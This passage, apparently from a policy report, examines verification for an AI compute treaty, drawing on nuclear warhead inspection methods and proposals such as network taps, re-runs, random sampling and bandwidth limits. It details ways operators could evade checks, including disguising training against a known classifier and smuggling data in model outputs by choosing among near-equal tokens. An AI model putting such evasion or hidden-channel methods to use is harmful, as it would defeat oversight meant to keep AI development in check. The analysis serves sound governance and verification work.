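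*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes one of the best-known examples, built by Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. The system's template consists of fewer than 20 numbers. A steel plate separates the processor that handles classified data from the one that runs the display, and once measurements begin, only numbered message codes pass between them. A welded steel case surrounds both processors. Inspectors can scan the case in about ten minutes to look for holes and check the crystal pattern in the welds, which is unique to each case.

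The system protects the template like this:

1. The host and the inspector each supply a secret random number.
2. The sealed processor combines the two numbers to make a signing key. The key disappears when the power goes off.
3. The processor measures the reference warhead and signs the result, which becomes the template.
4. At later inspections, the processor checks the signature before it compares another warhead with the template.

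Neither side can work out the key from its own number, so neither can sign a substitute. A treaty on AI could use the same method to stop anyone from swapping a reference recording after the inspectors leave.

The equipment and templates also need to be stored between inspections. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, mentions "dual-secure storage", from which the parties would take the equipment to each measurement.

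These systems have never been used under a real treaty. Sandia is now developing a third version with the same divided design (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*). But Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that nobody has yet authenticated an information barrier, which means satisfying inspectors that it does only what it should. The United States once certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors could not check it.

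### Punched cards, filters and preloaded detectors

Glaser and colleagues propose storing the template on a punched card to make it easier to trust. The host makes the card in private, and it holds 12 radiation counts and random padding, 512 bits in all. A simple reader passes the card's data to the inspection system, which computes and displays a public hash. The inspector then chooses a trusted warhead. If the warhead matches the card, both sides accept the card, and the public hash shows at later inspections that the card is still the same one. The inspector never reads the card but has good evidence that it describes a real warhead.

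The host can also reveal chosen parts of the card by laying a mask with holes over it. For example, the host might show the count from a known calibration source so that the inspector can check that the detector is working.

Other designs never record the secret. In Engel and Danagoulian's design, neutrons pass through the warhead and a filter whose composition only the host knows. If 30 percent of the neutrons get through both, the filter might pass 50 percent and the warhead 60 percent, or the filter 75 percent and the warhead 40 percent, and the inspector can't tell which. But if a second warhead gives a different result with the same filter, the two warheads aren't identical. The host supplies a new filter each time the warheads are turned to another angle, because reusing one would let the inspector compare the angles and learn about the warheads' shape.

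*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to hide measurement data by preloading the detectors with counts. Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would register 1,200 neutrons, and a genuine warhead lets through 700 of them. The host secretly loads the detector with 500 counts beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200. Every detector shows about 1,200 if the warhead is genuine, so the inspector learns nothing about what is inside. A fake that let through 800 would give 1,300, which exceeds the expected total by 100, nearly three times the usual random variation.

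A host could prepare detectors to match its fakes, so the inspector randomly assigns the detector sets to the warheads. Suppose the host prepares nine sets for nine fakes and one for a trusted reference. The reference gets the right set one time in ten. Otherwise at least one set is on the wrong object, and if the test misses the mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host's chance of avoiding detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers that chance. In an experiment with metal cubes in place of warheads, the method clearly detected three of four fakes, and the fourth was borderline.

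The newest design combines a secret filter with a very simple information barrier. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a counter from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, with no software and no digital chips. Inspectors can X-ray the parts or take them apart, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The device counts neutrons in two short time windows and shows each total on a row of lights. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons in one window and few in the other. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors.

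Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tested fakes with the wrong shape or worked out how to authenticate the detector and the neutron source. But their design shows how much easier it is to trust a small secret test than a large one. A punched card or a board of 500 parts could probably hold the toy classifier, but neither has room for a forest with 40,000 branching points.

### When the verifier owns the secret

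In warhead inspection, as in the escrow proposals, the secret belongs to the inspected state, but a workload classifier's secret belongs to the verifier. Because of this difference, methods that protect secrecy have to be changed or dropped, while methods that protect integrity mostly still work.

| Method | With the host's warhead data | With the verifier's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the first reference | Inspectors choose a weapon in service | Still works, if inspectors also control the code |
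| Published hash | The host can't change the template | The verifier can't change the parameters |
| Signing key from two random numbers | Neither side can substitute a template | Still works |
| Joint seals | Reveal tampering with the template | Reveal a theft but can't undo it |
| Pass/fail display | Hides the measurements from the inspector | Has to hide the verdict from the operator too |
| Secret filters and preloaded detectors | Hide the warhead's design from the inspector | Don't hide the parameters |

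Of the safeguards used for warhead templates, joint seals lose the most value when applied to a workload classifier. A host who breaks into a sealed box holding a warhead template learns only its own secret, but a data-centre operator who breaks into one holding the classifier's parameters learns the verifier's. It therefore makes sense to divide the material. The reference recordings could stay in joint storage at the data centre, since the operator roughly knows what they contain and wouldn't want them to leave. The fitted model, the threshold and the control tests should go to the agency.

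Filters and preloaded detectors fail for a different reason. They work for warheads because the owner of the secret can disguise the object the inspector measures. The verifier's parameters aren't in the operator's chips, so disguising the measurements wouldn't protect them. An operator might want to mask its own telemetry, but workloads vary much more than warheads of the same type, and a mask that hid this variation could also hide training.

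The reversal also affects who should supply the equipment. Seager and colleagues had the host supply it because protecting the host's secrets came first. By the same reasoning, the verifier should supply any machine that holds its parameters, but the operator would worry about hidden transmitters like those in UNSCOM's relay equipment. Kowitt and colleagues describe a check that could help, in which the inspector supplies several copies of the equipment and the host takes all but two apart. With ten copies, they put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/(10 × 9), or about 2 percent. A classifier agency could allow this check if it loaded the parameters only after the operator had finished taking copies apart.

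In two existing proposals, the verifier owns the secret. Scher and Thiergart describe a filter for the inputs and outputs of AI models. One country writes the filter, and another has to run it without seeing it or its verdicts. Scher and Thiergart consider hiding the filter a standard problem, like protecting a company's proprietary code. That seems optimistic if the state running the filter can open the machine.

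The other comes from arms control. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the inspector runs a radiation detector through a secret random sequence of settings before handing it to the host. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the results. In one trial of 100 measurements, none raised an alarm on the untouched detector, and 38 did after the researchers had tampered with its software.

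An agency could use a secret set of telemetry recordings in the same way, to check that nobody has replaced the classifier on a machine in the operator's building. It would have to take the machine back before running the test, or the operator might copy the recordings. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a test with an ordinary radiation source would miss malicious code that acts only when the detector is measuring weapons material. The agency's test would likewise miss a replacement classifier that let through only one state's disguised training, unless the secret recordings happened to include that disguise.

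## Publishing the classifier and keeping only the sampling secret

Every arrangement described so far keeps at least part of the classifier secret for weeks or months, which gives a spy time to steal it. A treaty could instead publish the whole classifier and hide only which chips or records the verifier will check, and when. That secret can be very short-lived, but it is useful only if the published test still works when operators know it.

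### The case for assuming an informed operator

Rahman and Tajdari treat white-box knowledge as the result of a successful theft. Under the 2026 proposal to publish the algorithm and hide only the sampling, it is the normal case. A state that might have to switch off a data centre because of a classifier will probably want to inspect the classifier first. If both sides inspect it as a condition of signing, both will have a copy and neither will need to steal one. Cryptographers similarly assume that an enemy knows the encryption method, and they protect only the key.

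Publishing the classifier also makes one-sided leaks of its parameters impossible, lets anyone look for a backdoor, and lets an accused state check a verdict the same day. The premise is plausible but not certain, since states might settle for limited tests or later disclosure.

An obvious objection is that publishing the classifier gives up the detection that a secret one achieves against uninformed operators. In the experiments, detection was about 95 percent for unfamiliar disguises but fell to as little as 6 percent when an evader had the current classifier. Publication would also give the classifier to the many states that could never have stolen it.

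Secret sampling doesn't make up for this loss. If the treaty published the toy classifier, an operator could hold its training at a score of 0.58 all day, and every window would pass no matter how many the verifier checked or when. Hiding the schedule stops an operator from pausing its training when a check is due, but it doesn't stop a disguise that always works. The proposal relies partly on disguises being expensive, which might not deter a state that is willing to pay and wait. A test that is hard to evade even when the operator knows all of it would be more reliable.

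### Recording everything and checking a little

The most detailed plan for such a test is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. The plan relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable.

1. The operator divides its chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred, that can exchange data with the outside only through monitored cables.
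2. A tap on each cable hashes the data and sends the verifier only the signed hashes. The operator keeps the readable data and a list of what it claims each part was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds that data into an isolated room in its own building. Computers there check it against the hashes and run the declared work again.
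5. If the results match, the computers check whether the work was permitted, such as inference on an approved model.
6. Only the verdict leaves the room. If nothing is wrong, it can be as short as the list of hashes that the verifier challenged.

This test checks whether the declared work, when rerun, produces the data that the tap recorded. It doesn't rely on the typical signs of training, so making training's power use resemble that of inference doesn't help. The operator still has to name a permitted computation that gives exactly the same output.

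The re-run therefore has to reproduce the original closely. Cankaya argues this is feasible for inference if the operator records the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and the draft lists many open questions for specialists.

### Who relies on which machine

Neither state has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya puts at least three small computer clusters in the isolated room, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers and receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. To clear a forbidden workload, a cheater would have to corrupt every cluster in the same way. A dishonest cluster could still block a verdict by disagreeing on purpose, which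 would convey one bit to the outside. The treaty would therefore have to limit how many disagreements it allows.

The tap works on the same principle. The verifier relies on it, but a splitter in the cable gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. Because the timing or colour of the light could still carry a hidden message, the operator's equipment receives the hashes and sends them out again as a fresh signal. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the operator didn't change the hashes.

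A state may not fully trust the powerful AI chips it needs for the re-runs, even if the chips are its own. In the draft, a much simpler trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but not the output the operator claims, so the chip can't fake a match.

Both sides have to inspect the parts that control where data goes: the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures that stop signals from bypassing the taps. The optical parts contain no digital logic. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, and either side could take one to a laboratory at short notice. Guards, cameras and spot checks would still have to protect the cables and the room.

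The taps are probably not the expensive part. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the upfront cost of tapping a data centre's external links at under 0.01 percent of the cost of the data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic between chips is harder.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the records shows a violation. One random check misses it with probability 1 − p, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

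1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1 percent and n = 300, 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so the chance is about 95 percent.

| Random checks | 1% of records show a violation | 0.1% of records show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one to detect the same fraction. But the same fraction is more computing in a larger data centre. Suppose 100,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days they do about 10^26, so a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would take up about 1 percent of the work. If the records covered all of that work evenly, 300 checks over the month would have a 95 percent chance of catching the run. A run of 10^22, where the draft treaty's monitoring begins,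 would take up 0.01 percent and require about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical as a replacement for the isolated room. Cankaya estimates that an operator with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to prove about 11,000 requests a day, assuming a fairly small language model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of all requests broke the rules.

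### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If it does so only with probability s, the chance of at least one alarm falls to 1 − (1 − ps)^n. With p = 1 percent and 300 checks, that chance is 73 percent for a test that catches 43 percent of the disguised training it examines, and 16 percent for a test that catches 6 percent. Both figures are too high if the operator keeps using a disguise that works.

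The test must also have very few false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of permitted windows. At that rate, 300 checks of an honest operator would produce about nine false alarms, so a single alarm would not prove a violation. Re-running the declared work should meet both requirements better, if the re-runs are exact.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes another test that the operator is allowed to know. Inference splits naturally into separate jobs, each using a fixed model and a fairly short input, whereas each step of training builds on the steps before it. The paper argues that a data centre couldn't pass the test while doing a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to pass it. If that is correct, the verifier wouldn't need to see confidential information or keep a classifier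 secret.

The records also have to be complete. A training run that stays within one group of chips may send nothing past a tap until it finishes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues say in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that a tap at the edge of a data centre doesn't directly prevent hidden work but makes it hard to get the results out.

Smuggling data out may still be too easy. An operator could hide data in its answers to customers by choosing between words that the model considers almost equally good. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one) if the checks tolerate small differences. At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 chips, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and exact re-runs would remove most of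 that capacity. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Data could also leave through radio signals or power lines, which the taps can't monitor.

The verifier could also try to leave no room for hidden work. It would fill the chips' memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces back too quickly for the operator to fetch them from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its disks, during which the chips couldn't serve customers.

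### What is left to steal

In this design, the operator commits to hashes of its records before the verifier draws the sample. The draw must be unpredictable until then, and a spy inside the agency can't leak it early because it hasn't been made yet. It hardly needs to be secret afterwards, because if the operator changed the records, they would no longer match the hashes.

If the verifier makes each draw an hour before announcing it, and secrets leak at the 5 percent a month assumed earlier for parameters, the chance that a given draw leaks before it is announced is about 0.007 percent, compared with about 5 percent for parameters kept in force for a month. Even a leaked draw would mostly give the operator an hour to prepare an excuse.

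It matters a lot whether the verifier chooses its samples before or after recording. If it has only a few probes and moves them between chips, it has no record of what it doesn't measure, so the schedule must stay secret until each measurement starts. An operator who knew that a probe would monitor a chip for the same eight hours each week could train without disguise for the other 160 and lose only 5 percent of the chip's time. Where storage allows, it is better to record everything and choose samples later, which also lets the verifier apply newer tests to old records.

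The verifier still has to protect the keys that sign the hashes, since a thief could use them to forge records. The hashes need less protection because several parties can keep copies and notice if one changes.

The most valuable secrets now belong to the operator. Its models and its customers' data enter a room that contains the verifier's machines, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from that room could matter. But the room might need only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. It is also on the premises of the operator, which would suffer most from a leak.

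A verifier could still use a secret classifier to make its checks more efficient, as long as the classifier wasn't the only protection. Suppose the verifier re-ran 300 records, choosing 150 at random and 150 with the classifier. If the classifier leaked, an operator with violations in 1 percent of its records might avoid all the targeted checks, but the random checks would still have a 78 percent chance of catching it.

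### Predictable draws and leaked schedules

A careless verifier could easily lose these advantages. The NSA's curve seeds came from a generator started from a computer's clock, and an agency might generate its samples the same way. If the operator knew the program and the minute in which the agency would start it, there would be only 60 possible draws, one for each second. If each draw selected 300 of a million records, the 60 draws would cover at most 18,000 records, and the operator could put its forbidden work in the other 982,000.

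An agency could make the same mistake by drawing up a whole quarter's schedule in advance, because the schedule would be another long-lived secret that somebody could steal. Iranian officials reportedly got three days' warning of an IAEA inspection, which shows how useful even one stolen date can be.

It is safer to draw each sample just after the hashes arrive, using random numbers that both sides have committed to and then revealed. This prevents the operator from predicting the sample and the verifier from targeting a customer it wants to spy on. Cankaya and colleagues already use a similar joint draw inside their tap to fill spare network traffic fields that could otherwise carry hidden messages.

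As with old logs, the treaty needs a rule for missing records. Cankaya treats a missing record as a failure. This rule is strict, but it is hard to relax safely. If the treaty excused 1 percent of challenges, an operator with violations in 1 percent of its records could fail to produce exactly those records. In 300 checks it would need about three excuses, which is the number the treaty would allow.

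A failed re-run is harder to judge, because it could result from cheating, a software bug or a stray memory error. If the verifier always accepts the innocent explanation, the checks no longer deter cheating. If it treats every mismatch as cheating, the treaty could collapse over a bug. Cankaya says the two sides need to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but leaves the details open.

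### Limiting the bandwidth instead

Another option is to make large-scale training physically slow. Chips that train a model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, while inference mostly needs to send short pieces of text in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, giving 128 chips fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The verifier would need to inspect the cables but not the operator's code. The limit also doesn't need to be secret, because knowing a cable's exact speed doesn't let an operator send data through it any faster.

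Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* develops a version of this approach. It divides a data centre into pods of 72 chips and limits each pod's traffic to one gigabit per second in each direction, at least twice what it estimates the heaviest ordinary inference needs. Standard training of a model ten times as large as today's biggest would require each pod to exchange about 3.3 terabytes at every step. At the permitted speed, each exchange would take over seven hours, while the computing for that step would take about nine seconds.

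A router would also send each request to a random pod, so that pods couldn't easily pass intermediate results to chosen partners. Lucid Computing estimates that this arrangement would make training such a model at least 350 times slower, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. But if an operator could choose which pods sat behind which router, the slowdown might fall to about 25 times. Auditors would therefore have to reshuffle the pods among routers at random, though everyone could see the result. The company hasn't yet built the system or tested it by attacking it, and it used an AI model to produce the estimates, so they need independent checking.

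Operators would mainly lose flexibility. Each pod could do nothing but inference, so web searches and running code would have to happen elsewhere, and researchers couldn't use the pods for fine-tuning or interactive experiments. Random routing would also require resending the whole conversation with every request. In return, the operator wouldn't have to show anyone its models or customers' data, or make its computations exactly repeatable. Lucid Computing sees the limits as a first phase that states could put in place quickly while engineers work on taps and re-runs.

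The design does little about smaller violations. It isn't meant to stop fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the training of models that fit inside one pod. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally, could reach more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit. Each group would be equivalent to at most 16 NVIDIA H100 chips and would use less than 40 megabits per second of traffic.

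Lucid Computing's limit is 25 times higher than that, although larger models on faster pods would need more than 40 megabits. A tighter limit would start to slow inference, and developers using DiLoCo could partly compensate by compressing updates further and sending them less often. Bandwidth limits therefore work better for a treaty that bans models much larger than today's than for one with a limit of 10^24. They also work only in data centres that the verifier knows about. An operator could hide small groups of chips among ordinary homes, and few governments would slow everyone's internet connection to prevent this.
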